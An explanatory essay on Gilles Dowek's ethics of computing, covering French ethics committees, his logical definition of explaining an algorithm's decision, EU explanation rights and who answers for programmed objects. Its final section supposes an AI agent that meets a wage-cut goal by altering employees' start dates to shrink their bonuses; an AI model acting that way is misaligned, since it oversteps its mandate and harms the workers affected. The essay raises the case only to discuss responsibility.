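# Gilles Dowek on the ethics of computing and artificial intelligence

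## Who Gilles Dowek was and the ethics committees he served on

Gilles Dowek (1966–2025) was a French logician and computer scientist. He worked at Inria, France's national research institute for computing, and taught at the École normale supérieure (ENS) Paris-Saclay. Most of his research dealt with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. His writing on the ethics of computing includes a 2023 paper on what it takes to explain an algorithm's decision, a 2022 chapter on whether a programmed object can have values, and some of his columns in the magazine *Pour la Science*.

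Alongside this writing, Dowek served on two French committees on the ethics of digital technology, CERNA and CNPEN. CERNA began in 2012 and mainly addressed researchers. CNPEN first met in December 2019 and advised the government and the public. Their reports and opinions are collective, and Dowek was one of nineteen members of CERNA in 2014 and one of twenty-seven at CNPEN's start, so a sentence in them is poor evidence of his own views.

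### Logic, proofs and aircraft

As a schoolboy, Dowek wrote a program for the game Mastermind that won him a Philips prize for young scientists in 1982. According to Université Paris-Saclay's career portrait *Gilles Dowek* (2024), it also helped him get into the laboratory of Gérard Huet, a logician at Inria. Huet later supervised his doctoral thesis, which ENS Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek, awarded the 2023 and 2024 medals* lists as "Démonstration automatique dans le calcul des constructions" (1991). The thesis dealt with getting a computer to find proofs unaided in the calculus of constructions, a formal language for writing both programs and proofs.

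An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into a result. A formal proof is a derivation of a statement by explicit rules, each step of which a computer can check, and a proof checker is the program that does the checking. Addition is enough to illustrate all this. Write S(n) for the number that comes after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(S(0)), and so on. Two rules then fix what addition means:

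n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Applying these rules repeatedly is an algorithm for addition. For 2 + 2, the second rule gives S(2 + 1) and then S(S(2 + 0)), and the first rule turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4. The same lines, each with the rule that permits it, make up a formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A checker confirms that each line follows from the one before by the stated rule. This requires no understanding of numbers. The checker also doesn't have to find the proof, which is usually the hard part.

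In this example, computing and proving are equivalent. The relation between them is the subject of *Les Métamorphoses du calcul* ("The Metamorphoses of Calculation"), the book that made Dowek known outside his field. It won the Académie française's grand prize for philosophy in 2007. Dowek summed up its thesis that December in *Mémoire vive*, an interview with Lescanne that the French computer science society later reprinted. The axiomatic method builds proofs from axioms and deduction rules. Dowek held that mathematics also needs computation rules, because people solve mathematical problems by combining reasoning with calculation. He traced the idea back through Euclid's algorithm to the mathematics of Mesopotamia, which was purely algorithmic and already sophisticated.

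One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians have a relatively short proof that relies on computation, but no short axiomatic one. Dowek told Lescanne that perhaps they had not looked hard enough, or perhaps no such proof exists. He thought the tools to settle the matter were still far off. In the 2023 paper on explanation, he returned to the question of what a small algorithm can do in place of a long argument.

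Dowek returned to Inria in 1993, after research posts in the United States, and found the field of computer-checked proof fragmented. Each group had its own proof system, with its own logic, and a theorem checked in one system could not be used directly in another. Université Paris-Saclay quotes his complaint about "small teams scattered around the world and competing with each other". He founded a research group, Deducteam, to address this problem, and the group built Dedukti, a logical framework in which users first write down the rules of a logic and then write proofs that follow those rules. Dedukti can check proofs from any system whose logic has been written in it. A proof can also pass from one such system to another, provided it uses no principle that the receiving system rejects.

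On his web page, *Gilles Dowek*, Dowek reports that he was also a consultant for the National Institute of Aerospace, a laboratory of NASA's Langley research centre, and took part in "the development and the proof" of ACCoRD (Airborne Coordinated Conflict Resolution and Detection), software that warns of aircraft getting too close and works out how to keep them apart. In a simplified version of the detection problem, s is the position of one aircraft relative to another and v is its relative velocity. If both fly straight on, the distance between them after a time t is the length of s + tv. They are in conflict if, at some t within the next few minutes, that distance falls below the required separation D. Because the square of the distance is a quadratic function of t, an algorithm can calculate its smallest value within those minutes and compare it with D², rather than trying every instant,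 which no program can do.

Testing such a program means running it through a sample of encounters, whereas a proof covers every encounter that the mathematical model describes. The proof covers nothing outside the model, so even though the theorem holds, the aircraft may still collide if a sensor reports a false position.

The Académie des sciences awarded Dowek the Grand prix Inria in 2023 and its medal for the history of science and epistemology in 2024. He said the awards recognised research with "three dimensions: social, epistemological and ethical". He died on 21 July 2025, aged 58, after three years with cancer (Dubois 2025, *Tribute to Gilles Dowek*). His laboratory announced a colloquium in his memory for 19 June 2026 (LMF, *Colloquium in memory of Gilles Dowek*).

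Dowek brought his scientific habits to ethics. *Le temps d’un au revoir*, the obituary from the French computer science society (SIF), transcribes part of a talk he gave in 2023 on how artificial intelligence may change the world. He told the audience that nobody can understand that world by first asking whether a thing is good or bad. They have to ask what it is, how it works and where it comes from before asking the moral question. This is a fair account of how he worked, though the order may never be so clean, since somebody has to decide which workings are worth describing.

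### CERNA and its reports

In 2010 Inria and the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, each began a study of the ethics of computing research. Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist, coordinated Inria's study, and Joseph Mariani coordinated the CNRS's. *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l’Information* (Mariani, 2014) describes the CNRS group, in which computer scientists worked with a philosopher, a physicist, a mathematician and a lawyer. The group met ten times in a year and held ten hearings. Both studies concluded that computing should follow the example of the life sciences, for which France had long had a national ethics committee, the CCNE.

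The two organisations then agreed to share one commission. They placed it under Allistene, the alliance of French public research bodies in computing, and CERNA was created in 2012. Max Dauchet, a computer scientist from Lille who chaired it for six years, gives this account in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), which Germain, Kirchner and Tessier edited. Université Paris-Saclay says Dowek helped create CERNA but does not say how. He was not in Mariani's group, and by 2014 he was Inria's deputy scientific director, so any part he had was more likely on Inria's side.

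Dauchet acknowledges that the commission, which had modelled its mission on the CCNE's, struggled in its early years to produce opinions because its subjects drew less attention then and were less clearly defined. Its public study days were more successful, and about a dozen of them attracted a thousand people, with growing numbers from companies, government offices, associations and the press.

CERNA published its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique*, in November 2014. The commission tried to make ethical reflection part of ordinary research rather than set new ethical norms, which it thought would soon be out of date. It asked research institutions to set up ethics committees to deal with practical cases one by one. It also asked designers to take account of tracing, meaning a record from which people can reconstruct why a robot behaved as it did, and wanted the resulting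 explanations adapted to experts, operators and users. Where a robot imitates a living being, the commission wanted researchers to ask what the resemblance is for, especially if the robot will be near children or frail people.

The report lists Dowek as a member of CERNA, but the working group that prepared it consisted of Raja Chatila, Dauchet, Laurence Devillers, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier. The report therefore gives no grounds for attributing the passage on explanations to Dowek, although his later work might suggest a connection.

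CERNA also produced a report on research ethics in machine learning, the family of techniques in which a program derives its behaviour from data; the English version dates from 2018. The commission wrote it for designers, engineers, developers and entrepreneurs as well as academics, and considered only scientifically plausible possibilities. It too is a text of the commission, whereas Dowek spoke in his own name in a 2017 talk at the Académie des sciences, "Éthique et algorithmes", for which the programme lists only him.

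### CNPEN and its opinions

By 2018 Dauchet had an ally in Jean-François Delfraissy, the president of the CCNE, who wanted computing expertise on that committee and digital questions included in the national debate on bioethics. On 15 July 2019 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, wrote to Delfraissy asking for an inquiry into the ethics of digital technology and artificial intelligence. Philippe set medical diagnosis, chatbots and automated vehicles as the subjects of a pilot phase, according to the summary of his letter in CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021). Delfraissy created CNPEN under the CCNE, with Kirchner as its director and many former CERNA members on it. It held its first plenary meeting on 4 December 2019.

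Within months, the pandemic changed the committee's programme. According to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), the committee took up the digital side of the health crisis on its own initiative in March 2020. It issued bulletins on tracking people, disinformation and remote medicine, and an opinion for two ministers on contact-tracing apps. It took longer to answer the Prime Minister's questions. CNPEN adopted its opinion on automated vehicles on 20 May 2021, the one on chatbots on 15 September 2021, and the one on medical diagnosis, jointly with the CCNE, in November 2022. In the vehicles opinion, the members questioned the usual reasons for promoting such cars. In their work on chatbots, they came across "deadbots", programs that imitate a dead person, and called for a public debate on them.

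CNPEN's last and best-known subject was generative AI. A minister asked for an opinion on it in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the committee adopted one on 30 June. *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) recommends that regulation require the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, to watermark their output so that users can distinguish it, as far as is reasonable, from human work. The committee also wanted European law to treat foundation models on the market as high-risk systems, except for those released openly under a non-commercial licence, whose makers would still have to meet transparency and evaluation requirements. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead gave general-purpose models a separate set of rules. CNPEN assigned legal responsibility to the companies that provide the models and those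 that deploy applications built on them, and extended moral responsibility to the designers and developers.

Dowek's name appears in the chatbots opinion only in the list of committee members. He was not one of the three rapporteurs who led the drafting (Chatila, Devillers and Grinbaum), the four other members of the working group, or the seven other contributors CNPEN thanks. The members present approved the opinion unanimously, so none objected enough to vote against it, but the vote doesn't show who argued for what.

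He was more closely involved in two texts from the spring of 2020. CNPEN lists him in the working groups for its first bulletin, on digital solidarity and the tracking of people, and for its opinion on contact tracing. Christine Froidevaux and Tessier were the rapporteurs of both, and the second group had more than twenty members. One annex to the tracing opinion compares methods for warning people that they have met someone infected, and draws on an article that was about to appear in *Pour la Science*. Dowek had a monthly column there from May 2014 to June 2021, so he probably wrote the article, though CNPEN does not name its author.

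Dowek's chapter on programmed objects is the only text connected with CNPEN that is clearly his. It is one of fourteen individual contributions in Germain and colleagues' book, which also contains five texts that came out of the committee's inquiries.

### What replaced CNPEN

CNPEN was set up as an experiment, and its members had pressed for a permanent and independent committee. The government created one by decree on 23 May 2024, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) presented France as the first country with a national committee of this kind. Kirchner became president in February 2025, but the Prime Minister did not appoint the twenty members until 4 September 2025 (Ministère de l’Économie's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025)), some six weeks after Dowek's death. Six of them had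 served on CNPEN: Chatila, Éric Germain, Grinbaum, Tessier, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists judges, an economist, a sociologist and the machine-learning researcher Francis Bach among the new members.

In 2026 the committee is working under Kirchner and relies on the CCNE for its administration and budget. On 7 April the CCNE and CCNEN published *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), a joint opinion on devices that read or alter the activity of the nervous system. They want the law to treat neural data as sensitive personal data and to ban invasive devices outside medicine. CCNEN numbers the opinion 10, apparently continuing CNPEN's numbering, which had reached seven with its opinion on generative AI.

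## A refused bank loan: what counts as an explanation

Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, held that a bank clerk who refuses a customer a loan ought to explain the refusal, and he named four values that an explanation serves. The customer learns the rules behind the decision (transparency), can check that they are the same for everyone (equality), and can improve her next application (agency). A clerk who explains also treats her as a rational being on the clerk's own level (dignity).

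If the clerk delegates the decision to a computer, the program has to generate the explanation too. The programmer then needs a definition of an explanation, whereas two people can rely on an informal agreement about what counts as one. Dowek looked for a definition in logic, where people already disagreed about whether a correct proof also has to show why its conclusion is true.

His own part in that argument went back to a holiday in Barcelona in 1988, when he saw a multiplication in a graffito:

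12345679 × 36 = 444444444

In *Quand un graffiti ouvre la voie*, Dowek (2015) recalled that working out the answer convinced him that it contained only 4s, but he felt there was more to understand and wondered why the first number had no 8. A decade later he began to think about the bad reputation of the four-colour theorem's computer proof. Critics said that the program might have a bug and that, even if it was correct, the proof didn't show why four colours are enough. Dowek doubted that a real proof has to explain anything, and he remembered the graffito as a simple way to separate proof from explanation. He opened his 2013 talk "Une démonstration est-elle une explication ?" ("Is a proof an explanation?") with the graffito. In his list of papers at ENS Paris-Saclay, he marked the 2023 paper as replacing that talk. By then he was using the distinction to demand more from computers than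 a correct result.

### Four proofs that explain nothing

The simplest definition would be that an explanation of a statement is a proof of it. This works well for some theorems. For example, the perpendicular bisectors of the sides of a triangle ABC meet at one point, and the proof shows why. Any point on the bisector of AB is equally far from A and B, and any point on the bisector of BC is equally far from B and C. The point where those two lines cross is therefore equally far from A and C, so it also lies on the third bisector.

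Dowek then gave four proofs that don't seem to explain anything. One is the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel, Haken and Koch reduced the infinity of possible maps to 1,482 and checked one by one that each has a technical property called reducibility. Dowek compared this to drawing 1,482 triangles and finding that the bisectors meet at a single point in every one, a coincidence anybody would want explained.

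If a weather model forecasts 19°C for Tokyo tomorrow, the computation proves that figure only for a fictional world that the model's equations define. Only measurements can show how closely that world resembles the real one. Even within the model, nobody can say why the answer is 19 and not 18. Each step seems to contain a little explanation, but there are too many steps for anyone to put these explanations together. Dowek was not alone in this view. The French article *Simulations, explication, compréhension* describes the idea that simulations predict without explaining as fairly common among scientists and philosophers.

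His third case is a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It is what he calls a data-centric algorithm, one whose result depends on a large mass of data. The program labels a new picture "dog" because the picture's average distance from the dog pictures in a database is smaller than its average distance from the cat pictures. Dowek thought that a proof based on the ears or the muzzle would explain the label, but that a proof based on average distances doesn't.

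The last example is 7678 × 3706 = 28454668, with two factors picked at random. The multiplication proves the result, and it is hard to imagine what an explanation would add.

### Why the 8 is missing

The Barcelona multiplication is different because its answer has a pattern. Since 36 is 9 × 4, one can first prove

12345679 × 9 = 111111111

and then multiply both sides by 4. Nothing in this argument depends on the 4. For every n from 1 to 9,

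12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n

so 12345679 × 63, for example, is 777777777. Lewis Carroll made a party trick of this. He asked a child for her favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had her multiply 12345679 by the result.

That still leaves 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 to explain, and Dowek did so by dividing 111111111 by 9. The first 1 gives the digit 0 and remainder 1. Suppose that after n steps the remainder is n. Bringing down the next 1 gives

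10n + 1 = 9n + (n + 1)

so the next digit of the answer is n and the new remainder is n + 1. The digits therefore run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as n + 1 is less than 9. When n reaches 8, the number to divide is 81, which is exactly 9 × 9. The last digit is a 9, nothing is left over, and the 8 never appears.

The argument also works in other bases. In any base b, the number written with the digits from 1 to b − 1 in order, skipping b − 2, gives a row of b − 1 ones when multiplied by b − 1. In base 4, for instance, 13 × 3 = 111 (seven times three is twenty-one). Dowek worked out the base-20 version for a "vigesimal" children's party.

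### The cut

In these arguments one proves something general and then applies it to a particular case, a pattern that logicians call a cut on the universal quantifier. Write A[x] for a statement about x, and ∀x A[x] for "A[x] holds for every x". The inference goes:

1. Prove A[x] for an arbitrary x.
2. Conclude ∀x A[x].
3. Apply this to a particular t and conclude A[t].

In the Barcelona example, A[n] is the statement that 12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n, and t is 4. A proof that used 4 in place of n from the start would still be valid, but the reader would not see that any other digit would also work. In Dowek's first definition, an explanation is a proof of this form, and it explains more when the intermediate statement is more general.

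The word "arbitrary" matters because someone could also establish the rule for n from 1 to 9 by doing nine multiplications, but that would be a list of cases, much like the proof of the four-colour theorem. Dowek illustrated the difference with the equation x² = 1800, which no whole number solves. Since 42² is 1764 and 43² is 1849, every number up to 42 is too small and every larger one is too big. This argument explains the result with two cases. Checking each number from 0 to 42 separately would also prove that they are all too small, but it would explain nothing. Dowek admitted that he had no exact limit on the number of cases an explanation can have. He thought a proof with twelve cases might explain less than one with two and more than one with 1,482. He compared the problem to separating microscopic from macroscopic objects; the line is hard to draw, but a quark is still microscopic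 and a whale macroscopic.

The refusal of the bank loan passes this test. The clerk might say that the bank rejects every application without a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the customer can't. The bank's rulebook serves as an axiom that proves this general statement, which the clerk then applies to this customer. Dowek could find no general statement to apply to the forecast, the cat-or-dog program or the random multiplication. He did consider a rule of thumb that it often rains in Strasbourg the day after it rains in Paris, because the prevailing winds come from the west. If this rule were reliable, it would explain the rain in Strasbourg, but the numerical forecast is more accurate.

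Dowek did not discuss one difficulty, which is that cuts are easy to make. For the random product, we can prove that 7678 × 3706 × n = 28454668 × n for every n by doing the multiplication once and then multiplying both sides by n. Setting n to 1 gives back the original statement. This proof has the same logical form as the Barcelona argument, but it explains nothing. The natural reply is that the 4 is visible in both 36 and 444444444, whereas here we added the 1 ourselves. That seems right, but it means that much of the explanation lies in noticing the pattern, which the form of the proof doesn't capture. Dowek came close to saying this when he called the discovery of the general statement the first step towards an explanation.

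### An algorithm and an input

Dowek then restated the definition in terms of algorithms. In a tradition that he traced to Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, a proof of ∀x A[x] is an algorithm that takes any t and returns a proof of A[t]. A cut therefore contains an algorithm and an input. Dowek proposed to call any such pair an explanation of a statement if running the algorithm on the input yields a proof of that statement.

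His everyday example is a book that arrives in the post. The book proves that a delivery was made, but doesn't explain why. The explanation is that somebody placed an order yesterday with a bookshop, which turns orders into deliveries.

But a weather forecast then counts as an explanation too, because it also consists of an algorithm (the forecasting program) and an input (the sensor readings). Dowek called this the weather forecast paradox. His answer was that the forecasting program is too large and runs for too long for anyone to trace it step by step. He compared the bank customer to a defendant who needs an interpreter because she doesn't speak the language of the court. The customer must also be able to understand what she hears. So he added the conditions that the program be small and run quickly. Both are matters of degree, so the shorter and faster the program, the deeper the explanation.

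He also suggested a cut-off based on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program and its input would count as an explanation if together they were shorter than the statement they explain.

This threshold gives odd results, which Dowek did not examine. "Your application is rejected" is shorter than the rule about guarantors plus the fact that this application has none. By this measure the clerk's answer, Dowek's own leading example, isn't an explanation. It could count as one if the rule were used to explain the bank's decisions on ten thousand applications, since that list is far longer than the rule. This fits the value of equality rather well, but it explains the whole list, while the customer asked about her own case.

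The threshold also accepts cases it should reject. When two random thousand-digit numbers are multiplied, the full statement has about 4,000 digits, while the input has only 2,000 and a multiplication program needs a few lines. The program and input therefore easily pass as an explanation, although Dowek had offered random multiplication as a case with nothing to explain. His condition on speed helps only if one specifies who is computing, since a laptop multiplies the numbers at once and a person with a pencil would need about a million small multiplications. The comparison with the interpreter is a better guide than the formula because it makes the quality of an explanation depend on what a particular person can follow. That is hard to formalise, but it is what the customer needs. Dowek called his definition a first attempt, and the threshold was only one way of completing it.

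### Rules that are clear and unjust

A bank could have a rule against lending to applicants of one gender or eye colour. Dowek accepted that citing such a rule would explain a refusal and make the decision completely transparent. Transparency is therefore not enough to make a decision good. But he thought people need an explanation before they can appeal to other values, such as gender equality, because they can object to a rule once they know what it is.

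However, the customer often can't see the unfairness in the rule. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and is easy to interpret. Alcarva had left sensitive attributes out of it, yet a marginalised group received favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. A neural network predicted defaults more accurately, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. Giving different weights to the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced accuracy.

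No explanation of a single refusal would have revealed this disparity, because it appears only when one compares groups. One can make that comparison without any explanation, using only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Dowek's claim that explanation is a prerequisite is too strong for this kind of unfairness, though it holds for a customer who wants to contest the rule applied to her.

### Explaining the decision that was actually made

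Dowek saw one possible way to find general statements about what a machine-learning program does. He imagined a program that has learned to tell landscapes with a crescent moon from landscapes with a full moon. In his view, pointing to the small square of a picture that contains the crescent amounts to saying that any image containing that square most likely shows a crescent moon, whatever else is in it.

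By his own standard this is only half an explanation, because nobody has proved the general statement. Even a proof would leave a gap that he did not address, because the definition doesn't require the algorithm in the explanation to be the one that made the decision. A statement can be true of all a program's outputs without describing how the program produces them. Suppose a bank's model refuses people because of their postcode, and every customer without a guarantor happens to live in a refused postcode. "The model rejects every application without a guarantor" is then true of all the bank's customers. But if a customer believes it and finds a guarantor, the model will refuse her again because of her postcode.

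Language models make this gap more important. A chatbot can write a fluent explanation of a refusal without any formal definition, but that text is also the output of a very large computation, and the customer can't tell from reading it whether the stated reasons affected the decision. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports a proof by three researchers in Germany that the most popular of the specialised explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

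AI-written proofs raise the older half of Dowek's problem. A computer can check such a proof line by line and establish that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still find it hard to say why it is true.

### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and an Austrian court had already found that the firm failed to provide it. It was still unclear what information the firm had to hand over.

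On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as an explanation (case C-203/22). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

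Dowek, like the ruling, would reject a long scoring formula as an explanation. He defined an explanation as an algorithm with an input, but he also required the algorithm to be small, fast and within the customer's grasp. The ruling differs from his definition in the words "actually applied", which rule out the misleading story about guarantors.

The judges also suggested telling the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Dowek's loan example, "The bank rejects every application without a guarantor", doesn't include this information. The rule explains the refusal, but to improve her application she needs to know what would get it approved, because she could find a guarantor and still be turned down because of her income.

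The EU now has a more specific law for bank loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 18(8), which LawPlayer reproduces, a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention and for a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, as SmarterArticles points out, whereas the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on it. The rules apply from 20 November 2026.

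The EU's AI Act adds a third right, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

On a literal reading, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is not entirely clear. That is the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 has no separate date. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. But the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

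A bank could still dispute that. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the amended Act largely exempts private operators of systems in use before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer refused a loan today has a stronger claim under the GDPR and the credit directive.

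## Can a programmed object have values, and who answers for it?

A customer who has learned why a bank turned her down may still want to know whom to blame. Dowek argued against blaming the algorithm, as many people would. He made this argument with Serge Abiteboul, a fellow computer scientist at Inria, in *Le temps des algorithmes* (2017), published in English as *The Age of Algorithms* (2020). In the chapter *The Responsibility of Algorithms*, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) accepted that an algorithm, like any tool, can do harm. Their example is a program that produces monthly payslips, which someone could easily alter to give certain employees a bonus because of their nationality, skin colour, gender or political opinions. They wrote that such discrimination is morally wrong whether a human or an algorithm carries it out.

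Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) are blunter in *Living in the Algorithmic Age*, an article they wrote for the English edition. They say that algorithms have no intentions of their own, that human beings designed them, and that "they are what we want them to be". They thought people fear algorithms as mysterious beings, perhaps with evil intentions, because they don't know how algorithms work.

But the same article compares algorithms to cathedrals, since thousands of people can work on a search engine. The "we" in that sentence therefore covers people who may never have met and may have wanted different things. Holding humans responsible rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't settle whether to blame the programmer, her manager or the company that runs the program.

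In the abstract for his talk at the Académie des sciences (*Les enjeux scientifiques de l'éthique du numérique*, 2017), Dowek said that ethical questions give rise to many scientific ones, as security questions had before them. Concern for privacy had led to work on making data anonymous, and plans for electronic voting had led researchers to design voting protocols and study their limits. He expected concern for fairness to prompt research too, and gave the example of Admission Post-Bac, the system that then allocated university places to French school leavers.

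Laurence Devillers, another speaker that afternoon, asked in her abstract who is responsible when a learning machine malfunctions. Abiteboul's abstract called for data analysis that is "responsible by design", by which he meant qualities such as transparency and fairness. Engineers can build those qualities into a program, but someone must still be responsible if the program does harm.

### The story of the manufactured double

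In May 2019 Dowek spoke at the Vatican, at a conference on AI and robotics organised by two pontifical academies. FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic medical associations, announced it as a survey of the technology's consequences in fields including health care, farming and armed conflict. Dowek (2019) began *Instinct, language, and artificial intelligence* by warning that the story in which human beings make a living thing in their own likeness, and it goes wrong, had "contaminated" reflection on the ethics of computing, and of AI in particular.

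Dowek saw no change in the core of the story from one version to the next, though the material changes: ivory for Galatea, clay for the Golem, body parts for Frankenstein's creature, wood for Pinocchio. Robots and computers joined them in the twentieth century, including HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The story seems a poor guide to harm when compared with the payslip program. In the story, harm usually occurs when a single creature escapes its maker's control. The payslip program may have many makers, and it discriminates by doing exactly what they programmed it to do. Anyone who expects harm to look like a rebellion is unlikely to search for it in accounting code.

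Still, a worry that resembles the Frankenstein story can be justified. Programmers know, independently of any myth, that programs often don't behave as intended. Dowek headed the passage "Keeping narratives at a distance", which is milder advice than ignoring the dangers the narratives describe.

Seven years later, another speaker at the Vatican took up the same comparison. Olah (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said that AI systems had not turned out to be the cold, calculating robots of science fiction. He described them as made of human words and compared creating one to giving life to a fictional character, which Dowek might have likened to Pinocchio. The comparison has some basis, because developers train language models on human writing. It is less misleading if one remembers that a character has an author, since people don't blame the character for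 what the novelist wrote.

Catherine Tessier, who served with Dowek on CERNA and CNPEN, edited a 2022 book with Éric Germain and Claude Kirchner. In her chapter, she urges readers to see through loose vocabulary that leads to excessive and often unfounded demands and promises. Germain and colleagues write in the introduction that people sometimes call digital systems "autonomous" or "intelligent", or even credit them with their own "ethics", and that these words can make the systems seem alive. The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. If a company sells a car as autonomous, it becomes easier after a crash to talk as if the car had made the decision. CNPEN's opinion on such vehicles used the drier term "automated driving".

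Committee member Alexei Grinbaum proposed in the same book that digital objects be made less unsettling by placing them within a long cultural history. This seems to conflict with Dowek's advice to keep more distance, since the Golem and Galatea are part of that history.

### Where the values are

In *Machine learning et éthique*, the abstract of a September talk, Dowek (2020) wrote that computing raises very different ethical questions from those that medicine has raised since Hippocrates, although he sat on a committee working under the national bioethics committee. He thought that people would have to rethink traditional values such as privacy and transparency, and that they now faced a new question, whether a non-human being such as an algorithm or a robot can have values. He found it most unexpected that computing reopened the question of what makes human beings singular, which people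 believed they had settled.

Dowek's 2022 chapter is titled "Un objet informatique a-t-il une éthique ?" ("Does a programmed object have an ethics?"). Germain and colleagues summarise its point as being that digital ethics is especially complex because it has to study the tensions between human moral values and those found in a programmed object.

A program can contain values in the modest sense that running it favours one outcome over another, and people care morally which one they get. The program doesn't have to understand those values or care about them. In the aircraft software that Dowek worked on, for example, the mathematics works equally well for any required separation D between aircraft. A larger D leaves more room for error, but fewer aircraft fit into the same sky. Someone has to decide how much delay a given amount of safety is worth, because geometry can't determine that, and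 the decision enters the program as the number D.

The payslip program can be worked through in the same way, starting from the version that Abiteboul and Dowek described. Suppose it calculates

pay = hours × hourly rate + bonus

and someone adds a rule that sets the bonus at €100 for citizens and zero for foreigners. The value is in one line of code. Whoever ordered the line answers for it, and so does the programmer if she knew what it was for. The employer owes the foreign employees their €100.

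Blame is harder to assign when nobody meant to discriminate. Suppose a company's personnel manager asks for a monthly bonus of €10 for each year of service. The database records only when each employee last started work, so the programmer counts the years from that date. Two employees first joined seven years ago. One has worked without a break and gets €70. The other left after four years to look after a child, returned a year later, and has worked for two years since. She gets €20 instead of the €60 she would earn if the programmer had counted all six years she worked.

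The program doesn't refer to gender, but if most people who take such breaks are women, it will tend to pay women less. It rewards uninterrupted service, which the manager never asked for and the programmer may have taken for a technical detail. If both believe in equal pay, their values are in tension with the one in the program. The manager can reasonably say that she didn't write the code, and the programmer that she was following instructions. The employer still has to correct the payslips, because it owes the wages and can find out what its program does.

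Formal methods would help a little with this example, because a person would have to choose a definition of "years of service", including what happens after a break, before anyone could prove that the program calculates the bonus correctly. The proof wouldn't show which definition is fair.

Now suppose that the company drops the rule and trains a model on ten years of managers' bonus decisions. If the managers favoured men, the model will probably learn to favour them too, and there is no line of code to delete. Max Dauchet, who had chaired CERNA, wrote in his contribution to the 2022 book that such systems adjust millions of parameters and exploit structures in a problem that nobody has given them and that people may not know. "They are what we want them to be" is false as a description of such a program, but it makes more sense as a claim about duty. The company chose the records and decided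 to use the model, and it could have compared men's and women's bonuses before paying them.

### Could the machine answer for itself?

Raja Chatila, a roboticist who also served on both committees, called the idea of an artificial moral agent nonsense in *Calcul algorithmique, responsabilité humaine* (2022). He discussed a much-studied dilemma about automated cars, in which every available manoeuvre will hit someone and the car must "choose" whom. Whatever the car does, he argued, its calculation comes either from an algorithm that people wrote or from a statistical model, probably one trained on simulations. In his view, the car calculates without deliberating, because the data mean nothing to it. He held that only human beings can understand a value such as dignity, and that nobody can express it mathematically for an algorithm to process.

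He also worried about calculation replacing deliberation. Data can represent a society accurately and still record its discrimination, so a better sample won't remove the problem. A manager who knows about past unfairness can decide to compensate for it. Another may do the opposite, but at least their decisions differ, whereas an automated system pushes every decision the same way.

Chatila's claim about mathematics is probably too sweeping. Dowek didn't define dignity either, but his logical definition of an explanation is an attempt to put one requirement of dignity into a form a program could use. Chatila could accept this and still deny that the program would understand why anyone wanted an explanation.

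Dowek based his argument about responsibility on autonomy. He wrote that human beings are responsible for their actions because they can decide on their own goals and how to achieve them, and that an artificial agent can do neither. This is true of a payslip program but no longer quite true of AI agents, which can work out their own steps towards a goal that someone gives them. If a company told such an agent to cut the wage bill by 2 per cent, the agent could do so by entering new start dates for people who have been on leave, which would shrink their bonuses, even though nobody had asked for that or written it into the code.

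Even so, it would be odd to hold the agent responsible. Someone who answers for harm has to pay for it or suffer some penalty, and the agent has no money and no job to lose. The company is responsible because it gave the agent its goal and access to the payroll. The developer may share the blame if it sold the agent as safe for such work. CNPEN divided responsibility for generative AI in much the same way in 2023. This argument doesn't depend on whether the agent has values, since a six-year-old has values and her parents still pay when she breaks a neighbour's window.

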